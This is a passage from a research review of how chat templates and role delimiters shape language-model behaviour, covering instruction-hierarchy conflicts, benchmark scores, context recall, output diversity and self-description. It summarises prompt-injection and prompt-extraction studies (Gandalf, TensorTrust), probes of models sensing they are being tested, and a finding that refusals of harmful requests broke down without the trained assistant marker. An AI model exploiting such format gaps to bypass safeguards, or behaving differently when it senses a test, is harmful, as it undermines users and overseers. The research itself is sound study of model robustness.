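Wang and colleagues suggest that the delimiters are too weak a signal. In the training data, task type and position in the text predicted the role just as well as the delimiters did. A pretrained model may be better at using those two cues, since few pretraining documents contain chat delimiters. The researchers first tried to strengthen the delimiters by training the numerical representations of the header tokens, but this made little difference.

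The researchers proposed changing the position numbers that a model receives for each token. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token would normally be at k + 1, but they moved it to k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. This changed the position number of every token in the user's message but kept the order within each message the same. The table gives the percentage of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted. The last column shows another remedy, ordinary fine-tuning on data that also include examples with the system and user contents swapped.

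| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Header tokens also trained | Position gap | Exchanged examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

The position gap improved three of the four results for Llama and made one slightly worse. For Gemma, it raised the two TensorTrust scores from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. Accuracy on ordinary password inputs changed by no more than two points for Llama and not at all for Gemma. However, fine-tuning on the exchanged examples did at least as well as the position gap on every attack set in the table, and much better on two. The researchers argue for the gap because new data only repairs the shortcuts someone has already found. Models fine-tuned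 on the exchanged examples still relied on closeness to the start, and adding the gap to that training reduced this reliance.

All these prompts followed the template, so the study doesn't measure the effect of removing the markers, but it weakens the assumption that a model identifies the speaker by the delimiters. A related paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), found that models infer the role of a text more from cues such as its style than from its tags. Most of these cues remain when a user leaves out the template, which is one reason to expect that a model will often still treat a bare question as something to answer.

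### When the system and the user disagree

When instructions directly conflict, released models often fail to prioritize the one under the system marker. In *Control Illusion* (2025), the instruction meant to have priority prevailed in an average of 10.1% of responses from the 8B Llama model, 16.4% from the 70B model, 40.8% from GPT-4o and 45.8% from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4o mini even though it generally follows instructions better, so this weakness is not simply a lack of ability.

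A low rate could still mean that the model favours whichever instruction it reads last. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in English or in Spanish. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then put both in a single user message. The measure of the system marker's authority is

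authority = rate of following the system instruction − rate of following the same instruction when both are in the user's message

Each of the eight instruct models followed single instructions at least 94% of the time. When instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time. The authority measure was positive for Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19), and close to zero for Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 E2B. It was negative for two Llama models and Qwen 2.5 7B, which means they followed an instruction less often when it was in the system message.

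The template may explain the result for Gemma 3 27B, since it has no system role and places the system text inside the user's turn. But Gemma 4 E2B also scored near zero, while larger models in the same family scored much higher. A model seems to give a marker authority only if it was trained to do so and is able to learn the distinction.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system in only 10% of conflicts, had an internal signal of the outcome. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. The probe predicted which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy on a balanced test. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%, so the activity held information beyond these surface features.

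Changing that activity by adding a fixed direction to one layer raised the rate of following the system instruction from 13.2% to 53.0% on four of the conflicts. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition, so a signal found by a probe is not necessarily a good means of control. The intervention was tested on one model and on conflicts over format, wording and style, so the results may not extend to safety rules. An earlier study, *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), reported broadly consistent results. Models detected conflicts between system and user internally, and more strongly than conflicts involving social cues such as expert authority or majority opinion, but they consistently resolved only the social ones.

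Contradictory instructions seldom led to refusals in these experiments. The share of responses with a refusal ranged from 0.1% to 6.9%, and many of those responses still did the task. Some models commented on the contradiction instead, most often Gemma 3 27B, which did so in 34.3% of its responses. The models usually answered despite the confusing prompts, though the experiments did not test non-conforming prompts.

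Developers now train models on data designed to teach which roles take priority. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of conflicts between roles from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that models can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut in this kind of training, although their model became more helpful on general safety tests. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases in which two roles set competing goals. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B on such cases helped them handle conflicts better in a wide range of tasks outside the training data.

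## Instruction following and accuracy with and without the expected template

According to premise 3, a model follows instructions less well when the prompt does not match its template. Researchers have tested this on instruction following, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Some results support the premise and others contradict it.

### A test made of checkable instructions

Most requests to a chat model have no single right answer, which makes instruction following hard to score. IFEval (short for Instruction-Following Evaluation) gets around this by using only instructions that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words, putting the whole reply in JSON or enclosing a title in double square brackets. The test has 541 prompts containing 834 such instructions, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). It reports two kinds of accuracy:

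prompt-level accuracy = prompts with every instruction followed / 541

instruction-level accuracy = instructions followed / 834

A reply that follows one of two instructions counts as a failure on the first measure and as one success out of two on the second. Each measure has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as written, so a polite sentence before a JSON object counts as a failure. Loose scoring ignores introductions, closing remarks and font marks (*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, 2025).

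IFEval does not check whether a reply is true or useful. This is an advantage here, since the score cannot fall merely because the model lacks a fact.

### Seven models with and without their templates

In *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), a community article on Hugging Face, Furman ran IFEval twice on each of seven open-weight models, once with the request alone and once with the request in the model's own template. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included Llama 2 70B Chat, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and Zephyr 7B beta. Furman averaged the four IFEval measures into a single score for each run.

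All seven models scored higher with the template. Zephyr, the weakest, gained the most, at 39 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals were about ±3 to ±4 points, so chance cannot explain a gain that large. The best model, a fine-tuned version of Mixtral, averaged about 63%.

For models that accept a system message, the formatted prompt also included one saying that the model was a helpful assistant, but this is unlikely to explain the 39-point gain. The settings for ending a reply may matter more. Furman's software had no stop text and let each reply run to 1,280 tokens. If a model without its template keeps generating text after its answer, the extra text can break a word limit or make a JSON object invalid even when the first paragraph was fine. Some of the gain may therefore come from ending the reply in the right place.

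A public leaderboard produced a similar comparison by accident. In 2024 a user named Yuma42 asked, in *Question: same model with very different scores*, why Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard listed one model twice, with IFEval scores of 41 and 75. The leaderboard's staff replied that the lower score came from a run without the chat template. Using the template therefore raised this model's instruction-following score by 34 points, but made little difference to its scores on the leaderboard's other tests.

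These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a controlled repeat of Furman's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Scores have risen a great deal since. LLM Stats' *IFEval*, a leaderboard of 64 models, shows an average of 0.8, with Qwen3.5-27B in the lead at 0.95. A model that scores this high under good conditions has little to gain from better formatting, but the leaderboard doesn't show how far its score would fall without its template.

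The closest recent evidence concerns programming. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruct models for financial work and compared testing in "foundation mode" with testing in "chat mode", which adds the chat template and rewords the tasks. On HumanEval, a coding test, Qwen3 32B scored 0.37 in foundation mode and 0.88 in chat mode, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.66 and 0.78. These gains reflect the new wording as well as the template. On most other tests, the researchers saw little difference between the two modes.

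### A small model in foreign formats

Furman compared prompts with and without a template, while Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested the wrong template. Manacá is a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.72 billion parameters. It was trained on a plain-text format with a fixed opening sentence and labels for the instruction and response, a Portuguese version of the format used for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The usual chat markers are therefore the wrong template for Manacá, and its tokenizer has no special tokens for them.

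The researchers asked simple factual questions using three prompts from the trained family and three foreign formats (ChatML and the formats of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two early chat models). None of the six replies in the foreign formats was useful. Asked about photosynthesis in ChatML, the model described a photograph of a plant. Asked for the states of Brazil, it listed computer parts. Asked about a football club in the Vicuna format, it invented a fan forum with visitor comments and a web address. One reply in the Llama 2 format consisted only of forum formatting tags.

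Menezes and colleagues also measured the average probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. It was 0.656 in the trained family and 0.347 in the foreign formats. This supports premise 2 for this model, because it suggests that the foreign prompts were unfamiliar to it. These probabilities don't measure accuracy, since a model can be confident and wrong.

The model did not answer correctly in its trained format either. When the researchers worded a question five ways in that format, it gave five different false answers. The foreign formats therefore could not lower its accuracy, but they did make it lose track of the question. It also rambled in every example the researchers describe, without declining to answer or saying that it did not know.

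The test is too small to estimate a failure rate, with six replies from one run and four to six questions in each part of the study. The researchers also used unfinished versions of the model from before its safety training. A model with 1.72 billion parameters has been trained on much less text than a large one, and probably on few documents containing ChatML, so larger models may handle an unfamiliar format far better. The examples are still good evidence that the wrong template can destroy a reply altogether.

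### Mathematics answers that got worse with the template

The clearest contrary evidence comes from the appendix of *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a model gives better answers if it skips or repeats some of its layers. The researchers first needed a prompt that produced answers their software could read, and they tested whether to wrap it in the chat template.

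The models answered mathematics problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The prompt told the model to output only the final answer, inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. It then showed one solved example, "What is 1+1?", repeated the instruction with the real question and ended with "Answer:". Each model answered 200 questions, always choosing the most probable next token and stopping after 50 tokens. A program extracted the boxed answer and compared it with the correct one.

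Accuracy fell for all six models when the researchers applied the template to this text. The first two columns of figures below give the percentages. The last two come from a larger run on 10,000 questions, in which the chat version presented the solved example as a separate user message and assistant reply.

| Model | Plain text, 200 questions | Same text with template, 200 questions | Plain text, 10,000 questions | Example as chat turns, 10,000 questions |
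|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

Of the 200 questions, Qwen3-8B got one fewer right with the template and Qwen2.5-3B got four fewer. Both differences could easily be chance. The other four losses were larger, and Qwen3-32B went from 80 correct answers to 2. For three of the Qwen models, the template also added a system message, so the delimiters were not the only change.

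The larger run suggests that much of the loss came from how the text was placed inside the template. When the example was written as proper chat turns, the loss for Llama 3.2 3B shrank from 18 points to 0.4, and Qwen3-32B did far better than with plain text. The comparison is rough because the chat version also had a shorter instruction and a different grading program. Four of the other models still did somewhat worse with chat turns, so the plain prompt keeps a small advantage for most of these models.

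### How much of the loss is lost ability

Other results in the same appendix suggest that accuracy fell from 40% to 1% because the program often had no boxed answer to read, rather than because the model had become worse at mathematics.

In one test, Westerhoff and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that used the chat template, asked for a boxed answer with no explanation and included no example. The model left out the box in 91.2% of its replies, and its accuracy was 5.1%. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the reply, every reply had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6%. The template and the question were unchanged, so the model could solve many more of these problems than its first score showed.

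In this case the model did not follow a simple instruction about form, even though the template was correct. This is likely because chat training rewards explanation. A model that has learned to work through a problem before answering will start doing so at the start of the assistant's turn, and 50 tokens are often too few to reach the answer.

The limit on length can even reverse the comparison. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B arithmetic word problems from a set called ASDiv, using an instruction without a solved example:

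| Maximum length of reply | Plain text | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.4% | 40.1% |
| 512 tokens | 89.8% | 83.3% |

Here the plain prompt led the model to reason at length, and almost none of its replies reached a boxed answer within 50 tokens. The template scored 40 points higher than the plain prompt under that limit but 6.5 points lower when replies had room to finish, so a researcher who ran only one of the tests would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts.

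The template's effect also depends on whether the prompt includes a solved example. On the easiest level of the MATH questions, applying the template cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 39.7% to 9.9% when the prompt gave an instruction without an example, but only from 73.8% to 71.6% when it included one. With the example included, accuracy on the next two levels was slightly higher with the template than without it.

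These results rule out the simple form of premise 3, that any departure from the template lowers performance. They are weaker evidence that models reason better without the template, because a short limit and a strict grading program explain many of the differences.

### Why both results can hold

An IFEval prompt contains only a request. To score well, the model has to treat the text as a request, begin a reply, keep to the stated conditions throughout and then stop. Base models do this poorly, and instruct models learn to do it with the template's delimiters in place. When Furman removed the template, the prompt no longer showed where the request ended or that a reply should follow.

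The plain mathematics prompt supplies most of what is missing. The solved example shows the form of the answer, the word "Answer:" marks where it goes, and the grading program ignores anything after the first complete box, so a model can do well by merely continuing the pattern. Worksheets with solved examples are also common in pretraining text, so premise 2 may not hold for this prompt.

Some tests ask even less of the model. In a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, the model writes nothing. The software computes the probability of each permitted answer a and takes the largest:

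chosen answer = the a with the highest log p(a | prompt)

The model cannot ramble, refuse or run out of tokens under this method, so the template can affect accuracy only by changing how the model ranks the answers. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) used the method on four-option quiz questions. They tested 30 open-weight models without a template and also tested the 27 that had a template with it applied. Average accuracy in English was slightly higher with the template (0.53) than without it (0.51), partly because the three models without a template, which had all scored below average, were left out of the higher figure.

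Some models' scores shifted a lot with the template, which the averages do not show. About half of the models gained. OLMo 3.1 32B rose from 0.45 to 0.54, and Gaperon 8B, a French model, from 0.44 to 0.53. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.50 to 0.37, and the 9B version from 0.43 to 0.34. The losses may occur because a chat model rarely starts its reply with the bare text of an option. The software then compares several improbable openings, and small differences in style can affect the result more than the model's knowledge does.

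*CaLLM* (2026) found similarly mixed results with Gemma 3. On a collection of eight tasks, the model averaged 0.31 with plain Alpaca labels and 0.21 in Gemma's own chat format, with the largest drops on tasks with structured output, such as code completion. On another collection of 19 tasks, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but scores on tasks that require written text and tasks that require a choice moved in opposite directions. These results bear on premise 3 only if the model was the instruct version.

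Some instruct models seem to depend on the chat format even for tasks that a base model could do by continuing the text. HumanEval prompts are the beginnings of Python functions, yet Qwen3 32B more than doubled its score on them in chat mode. The same model also did best on the mathematics questions when they were in proper chat turns. The size of the effect cannot be predicted from the task alone.

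### Mismatches that test software creates

Most researchers assemble these prompts with a program such as lm-evaluation-harness. Many of its tests were written when people mainly evaluated base models, and applying the chat template doesn't change their wording.

Without a template, the program puts a space between the prompt and the answer it scores, as in "Answer: blue". With the template on, according to the program's documentation, it omits the space to avoid interfering with the template's formatting. As with the two Llama 2 brackets, a word with a space before it and the same word without one are usually different tokens. If the program kept the space after the assistant's opening, it would compare the probabilities of tokens that the model seldom uses to begin a reply.

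Models differ in how well they tolerate this kind of error. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in early trials, an extra space after the final colon disrupted several base models, which often ended the text immediately. Instruct models handled it. The result of a comparison between base and instruct models could therefore depend on whether the prompt ends with a space.

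With the template on, the program also turns each solved example into a user message and an assistant reply, unless the researcher switches this off. In the mathematics study, Qwen3-32B did much better with this arrangement than with a single block of text. But the cue "Answer:" stays at the end of the user's message, where a real user would be unlikely to type it.

Caillaut and colleagues object to this practice in general, calling it "at best, outdated" for modern instruct models. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The version for base models lists the options and ends with "Answer: Let's think step by step", so that the model naturally continues with reasoning. The chat version puts the same words in the user's turn. In Qwen3's format, an empty reasoning section follows, and the model has to reason in the visible part of its reply, which is not where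 it learned to do so.

The study rewrote every task it used. In its version of MMLU-Pro, the system message says how the answer should end, the user's message contains only the question and its options, and the reasoning goes in the section that Qwen3 reserves for it. This is probably closer to how people use the model, but it also means that the study's two modes differ in wording, in the position of the reasoning and in the delimiters, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain on HumanEval comes from each. A cleaner experiment would run each wording both with and without the template.

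Software can also apply the wrong template. Manacá's tokenizer has no stored template, and Menezes and colleagues warn that the usual automatic function will produce the wrong format by default. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a user called Etherll complained in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation* that a model built from Qwen2.5-7B scored much lower once the leaderboard tested it with its template. The staff answered that a model with a template should be tested with it. That rule is sensible, although a modified model may carry a template that no longer suits it. At the time, the leaderboard showed only the most recent result, whether or not the template had been used.

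Researchers can reduce these problems by checking how many replies the grading program fails to read. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) adapted the harness's tasks to the Gemma 4 template. When the model answered without reasoning, the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted options in multiple-choice tests. When it reasoned first, they read its choice from a final answer line. The paper reports that no reply was invalid or unreadable in any test, which lets the researchers rule out formatting as the cause of their differences in reasoning mode, as few comparisons of templates can.

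Hosted models further limit the choice of method. Likelihood scoring needs the probabilities of text that the researcher supplies, and the harness supports it only through interfaces that accept a raw prompt. Researchers using an interface that takes a list of messages have to grade what the model writes and deal with problems caused by its length and form.

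## How the template changes use of context, variety and other behaviour

Compared with the bare prompt, a correct template can help a model follow instructions but can make it worse at finding a fact in a long text. It also makes answers to open-ended requests more alike and changes how the model describes itself.

### Finding one sentence in a long text

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, studied how well models use material that the user supplies. They hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. In their example, the answer is to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. A program then checked the output for the answer's keywords:

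recall = (1/|K|) · Σ 1(w appears in the output), summed over every keyword w in K

K is the set of keywords, and each term is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't, so an output with three of four keywords scores 0.75. Each result is an average over 400 tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 needle positions.

The task requires little instruction following, so it is a fair way to compare base and instruct models. The researchers also supplied the first words of the answer, so a base model only had to continue the sentence. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in three conditions: the base model, the instruct model with its template, and the instruct model without the template. The last two conditions use the same trained parameters, so any difference between them comes from the prompt.

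The template lowered recall in all eight instruct models, by 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.9207 with the template and 0.9578 without it, so the template nearly doubled the share of missing keywords. The 7B version scored 0.9917 with the template and 0.9975 without it, a difference too small to mean much, since rewording the prompt changed the scores by a similar amount.

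Removing the template did not always fully undo the effect of fine-tuning. The 13B model's recall, averaged over four wordings, was 98.9% in the base version, 96.1% in the instruct version without the template and 91.5% in the instruct version with it.

The results for this task contradict premise 3, that a model does worse outside its trained format. But the supplied opening makes the bare prompt easy to continue, much as the cue "Answer:" did in the mathematics tests.

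### Whether reduced attention causes the loss

In these models, attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Every layer has several attention heads, and the weights of each head sum to 1. Wang and colleagues suspected that a head gives text less weight once the template marks it as the user's.

The researchers picked the attention head in a middle layer that gave the most weight to the user's text, and measured its attention as the model began to answer. With the template, the share of attention on the user's text fell in every model and the share on the assistant's text rose. The researchers excluded attention on the template's own tokens and rescaled the rest, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the shift.

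This evidence is only a loose correlation. Attention to the user's text also fell in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that still found the needle every time in texts under 4,000 tokens.

The researchers then intervened by changing the weights while the model ran. If A(x, y) is the weight that token x gives to token y, the new weight is

A′(x, y) = A(x, y) / Z if y belongs to the user's text

A′(x, y) = α · A(x, y) / Z otherwise

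where α is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the weights sum to 1 again. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the user's text and 0.4 to everything else. With α = 0.5, the 0.4 shrinks to 0.2, Z is 0.8, and the user's share rises to 0.75. The researchers applied this to one head in each layer of the two Llama 2 models:

| Test | Model | Template | Template with steering | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
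| Needle (recall) | 7B | 0.9917 | 0.9935 | 0.9975 |
| Needle (recall) | 13B | 0.9207 | 0.9375 | 0.9578 |
| QuAC (score) | 7B | 22.20 | 22.20 | not reported |
| QuAC (score) | 13B | 18.60 | 19.00 | not reported |
| DROP (score) | 7B | 44.22 | 44.16 | not reported |
| DROP (score) | 13B | 46.20 | 45.84 | not reported |

Steering closed a little under half of the gap in recall for the 13B model and about a third for the 7B model. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose α by its results on the needle test. On QuAC, where a passage answers the questions directly, steering helped a little or not at all. Both models did slightly worse on DROP, which also requires counting, sorting or adding up facts from the passage. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that forcing attention onto the user's text can impair other abilities, though the losses are small enough to be noise.

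The partial recovery is evidence that reduced attention contributes to the loss, which the correlation alone could not show. But more than half of the gap remains, and the researchers accept that attention may not fully explain the bias.

### A marker for requests that depend on the text

Wang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. A model can answer many training requests from what it already knows, so it may learn that the user's text matters little. To find the requests for which the text does matter, they used an already fine-tuned model to score each reply in the training data:

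score = (1/|Y|) · Σ maxₕ Σ Aₕ(y, x)

The outer sum covers the tokens y of the reply Y, and the inner sum covers all the user's tokens x up to that point. For each reply token, the score uses the head h that gives the user's text the most weight. The researchers counted a request as context-dependent if its score was above 0.6. By this standard, only 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, a popular set of training conversations, depended on context. The share was 18% in another set, UltraChat, and 23% in a third, WizardLM.

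The remedy was to add a new special token to the end of these requests before fine-tuning. A user can later add the same token to any request that the model should answer from the supplied text. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on each of the three datasets, with and without the token. Scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain in recall was for Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT, from 0.34 to 0.70. (These needle tests did not supply the start of the answer.)

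However, the token lowered the same Llama 2 model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat quality, from 6.5 to 5.7. When the researchers trained the model on UltraChat instead, the token lowered its recall slightly, from 0.985 to 0.973.

Because this experiment changed the training, the gains are good evidence that the marker works. They don't prove that it works through attention, because the selected requests may share other features that the model also links to the marker. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) offers some support for the view that the training data is responsible. Models trained on examples with relevant context attended more to the supplied text, while models with standard training attended more to their own output.

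### From the full template to the bare request

Variety is a different kind of cost, because it concerns how a model's answers to one request differ from each other. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared four ways of presenting the same request to an instruct model:

- **Full template.** The model's own chat format.
- **Fake template.** The same layout with invented, meaningless tags in place of the real markers. The Llama version kept the word "user" inside the tags. The Qwen version used "usr" and "bot" and kept Qwen's default system message.
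- **Plain role labels.** The word "user" and a colon before the request, and "assistant" and a colon after it.
- **Bare request.** Only the instruction, such as "Please write a news about a random topic."

The main comparison was between the full template and the bare request, on five small instruct models and nine tasks. For common-sense questions and story completion, each model wrote ten replies to each of 512 prompts per task. The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

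diversity = average over prompts of the average over pairs of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two replies to the same prompt. Identical replies score 0. For open-ended requests, the model wrote 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations. GPT-4o gave each reply a label, such as its topic or title, and the measure was

label diversity = −Σ P(e) log P(e) / log |E|

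where P(e) is the share of replies with label e and E is the set of labels. This formula cannot exceed 1, but many of the published scores do, so they are probably entropies without the final division. The table shows one task of each kind:

| Model | Short stories, template | Short stories, bare | Travel, template | Travel, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.385 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
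| Tülu 3 8B | 0.392 | 0.555 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.176 | 0.374 | 1.02 | 3.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.467 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.260 | 0.372 | 1.65 | 3.23 |

The bare request gave more varied output than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. In one example, nearly all the news headlines written with the template were about science, while the bare request also produced headlines about sport, health and politics. The gap persisted across the sizes of Qwen3 that the researchers tested.

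### Structure or particular tokens

In Yun and colleagues' test on three models and three tasks, replacing the trained special tokens with a fake template raised variety only modestly. If those tokens had caused the loss of variety, replacing them should have restored most of it. Plain role labels gave more variety than either template but much less than the bare request. The general layout of a conversation therefore seems to matter more than the exact markers, which fits the earlier finding that Llama 2 could learn to follow instructions just as well with the letters A and B as its role names.

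This result also complicates premise 2, that a non-conforming prompt falls outside the condition the model learned. The model responds to a fake template with the wrong tokens much as it does to the real one, presumably because the fake template, unlike a bare request, still looks like a chat. The test doesn't fully separate layout from wording, since some fake templates kept the role names. The researchers also show the results only as a bar chart.

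The narrowing begins early in the reply. Yun and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its replies to 128 instructions. Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability. Entropy was lower with the template, so the model settled on one direction sooner. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, increased variety less with the template than without it.

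Asking for variety did not reliably increase it. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, adding a request for diverse output raised the variety score for short stories only from 0.199 to 0.226, compared with 0.377 for the bare request. The added request raised the score for travel recommendations above that of the bare request but cut the score for books by more than half.

### Variety and quality

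A model can score higher on diversity by producing more ideas or by failing to answer the question. To check quality, Yun and colleagues had models answer 805 general questions up to 32 times each and used a reward model to pick the best reply. Replies written with the full template won more often than replies to the bare request at every number of attempts, so the bare request's extra variety came with weaker answers.

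The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 3B base model without any template and tested it with bare requests, which matched its training. It followed instructions about as well as the version trained and tested with a template (both scored 0.31 on IFEval), while the template-trained version scored 0.16 on bare requests. The researchers conclude that the model without a template was about as varied as the template-trained model given bare requests. This is nearly right for one story task, but on the two short-story tasks the model without a template gained less than a third as much variety over the full template as the template-trained model did. Much of the template-trained model's extra variety on those two tasks seems to come from the mismatch between bare requests and its training, rather than from the absence of template markers.

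*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) found a similar effect in 14 open-weight models that each wrote 50 metaphors about time. With their templates, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without the templates, they also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The comparison is based on a plot of the outputs, not a diversity score.

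Kwon and Zou also found that models sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase when given vague openings such as "Actually," with no template. This happened in 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Qwen models. When they put a vague opening in the template instead, models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted.

The template only partly explains uniform answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through its training stages. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the final instruct model, which had broader data, lost 66%. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the variety, and they conclude that changing how the model is used cannot solve the problem alone. But they did not test removing the chat template,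 which could still restore some variety, as Yun and colleagues report.

### An internal signal of being tested

The template can also affect measurements of a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that models distinguish tests from ordinary use. For each layer, the researchers averaged the model's activity on test-like prompts and on prompts that resembled normal use, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe direction. They then projected the activity from other labelled prompts onto this direction to see how well it separated the two kinds.

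The measure of separation was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance. The researchers reported

signal = |AUROC − 0.5|

for the best layer of each model. An AUROC of 0.8 gives a signal of 0.3, but so does an AUROC of 0.2, where the probe ranks the prompts the wrong way round. Choosing the best layer afterwards also tends to raise the result.

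The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b with three templates, which they describe as Hugging Face's default, a mock version of harmony and a Jinja2 template. The signal peaked substantially higher with the default. They suggest that the developers had optimized the default for the model, but they did not test this. How the prompts differed is also unclear, because Hugging Face's templates are normally written in Jinja too.

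This is weak evidence about how strongly the template affects such a signal, because it covers only one model and the text gives no figures. It does suggest that researchers should keep the template fixed when they compare models this way. It doesn't show that one template makes gpt-oss-20b more aware of being tested, since the probe may simply work better with that template.

Probes of this kind can also respond to the layout of a question. In Devbunova (2026), *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a probe was trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. When ordinary requests were rewritten in a benchmark layout, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on data that mixed layout and purpose cut this to 7.2%. The experiment used only Llama 3.1 8B and changed the text of the user's message, not the chat template.

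### How the model describes itself

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested the template's effect on persona directly. Eight pairs of base and instruct models, with up to nine billion parameters, answered ten prompts about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Another language model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer ("I'm just a language model") or a claim of experience ("I feel").

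| Condition | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers claiming experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The template made all eight instruct models give more disclaimers and claim experience less often. Without the template, the instruct models claimed experience more often than the base models did, so removing it did not simply restore the base models' behaviour.

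Maczan then found a direction in the internal activity of each of three models by subtracting the average activity without a disclaimer from the average with one. Adding this direction without the template raised the disclaimer rate from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, about the same rates as with the template. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate rose from 28% to 50%, higher than with the template. This shows that the direction can produce disclaimers, but not that the template works through it. A random direction of equal size had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points, so the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

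A model that gives a disclaimer may still go on to answer, so a disclaimer is not a refusal. But these models became less likely to deny or limit their abilities when the template was missing, the opposite of what premise 4 would suggest. The content of a conversation can also influence persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings can pull it away from its usual assistant character.

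Values may be less sensitive to the template than self-description. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models of up to three billion parameters on text that included first-person reflections based on a written set of values. When they replaced the trained assistant marker with a plain-text one, the models' choices in moral dilemmas and in questions about the written values barely changed, but their resistance to harmful requests broke down. The researchers infer that values lie deeper than refusals. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the value tests compared the probabilities of fixed options, while the harmful-request tests scored the models' written replies.

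## Whether non-conforming prompts raise or lower refusals

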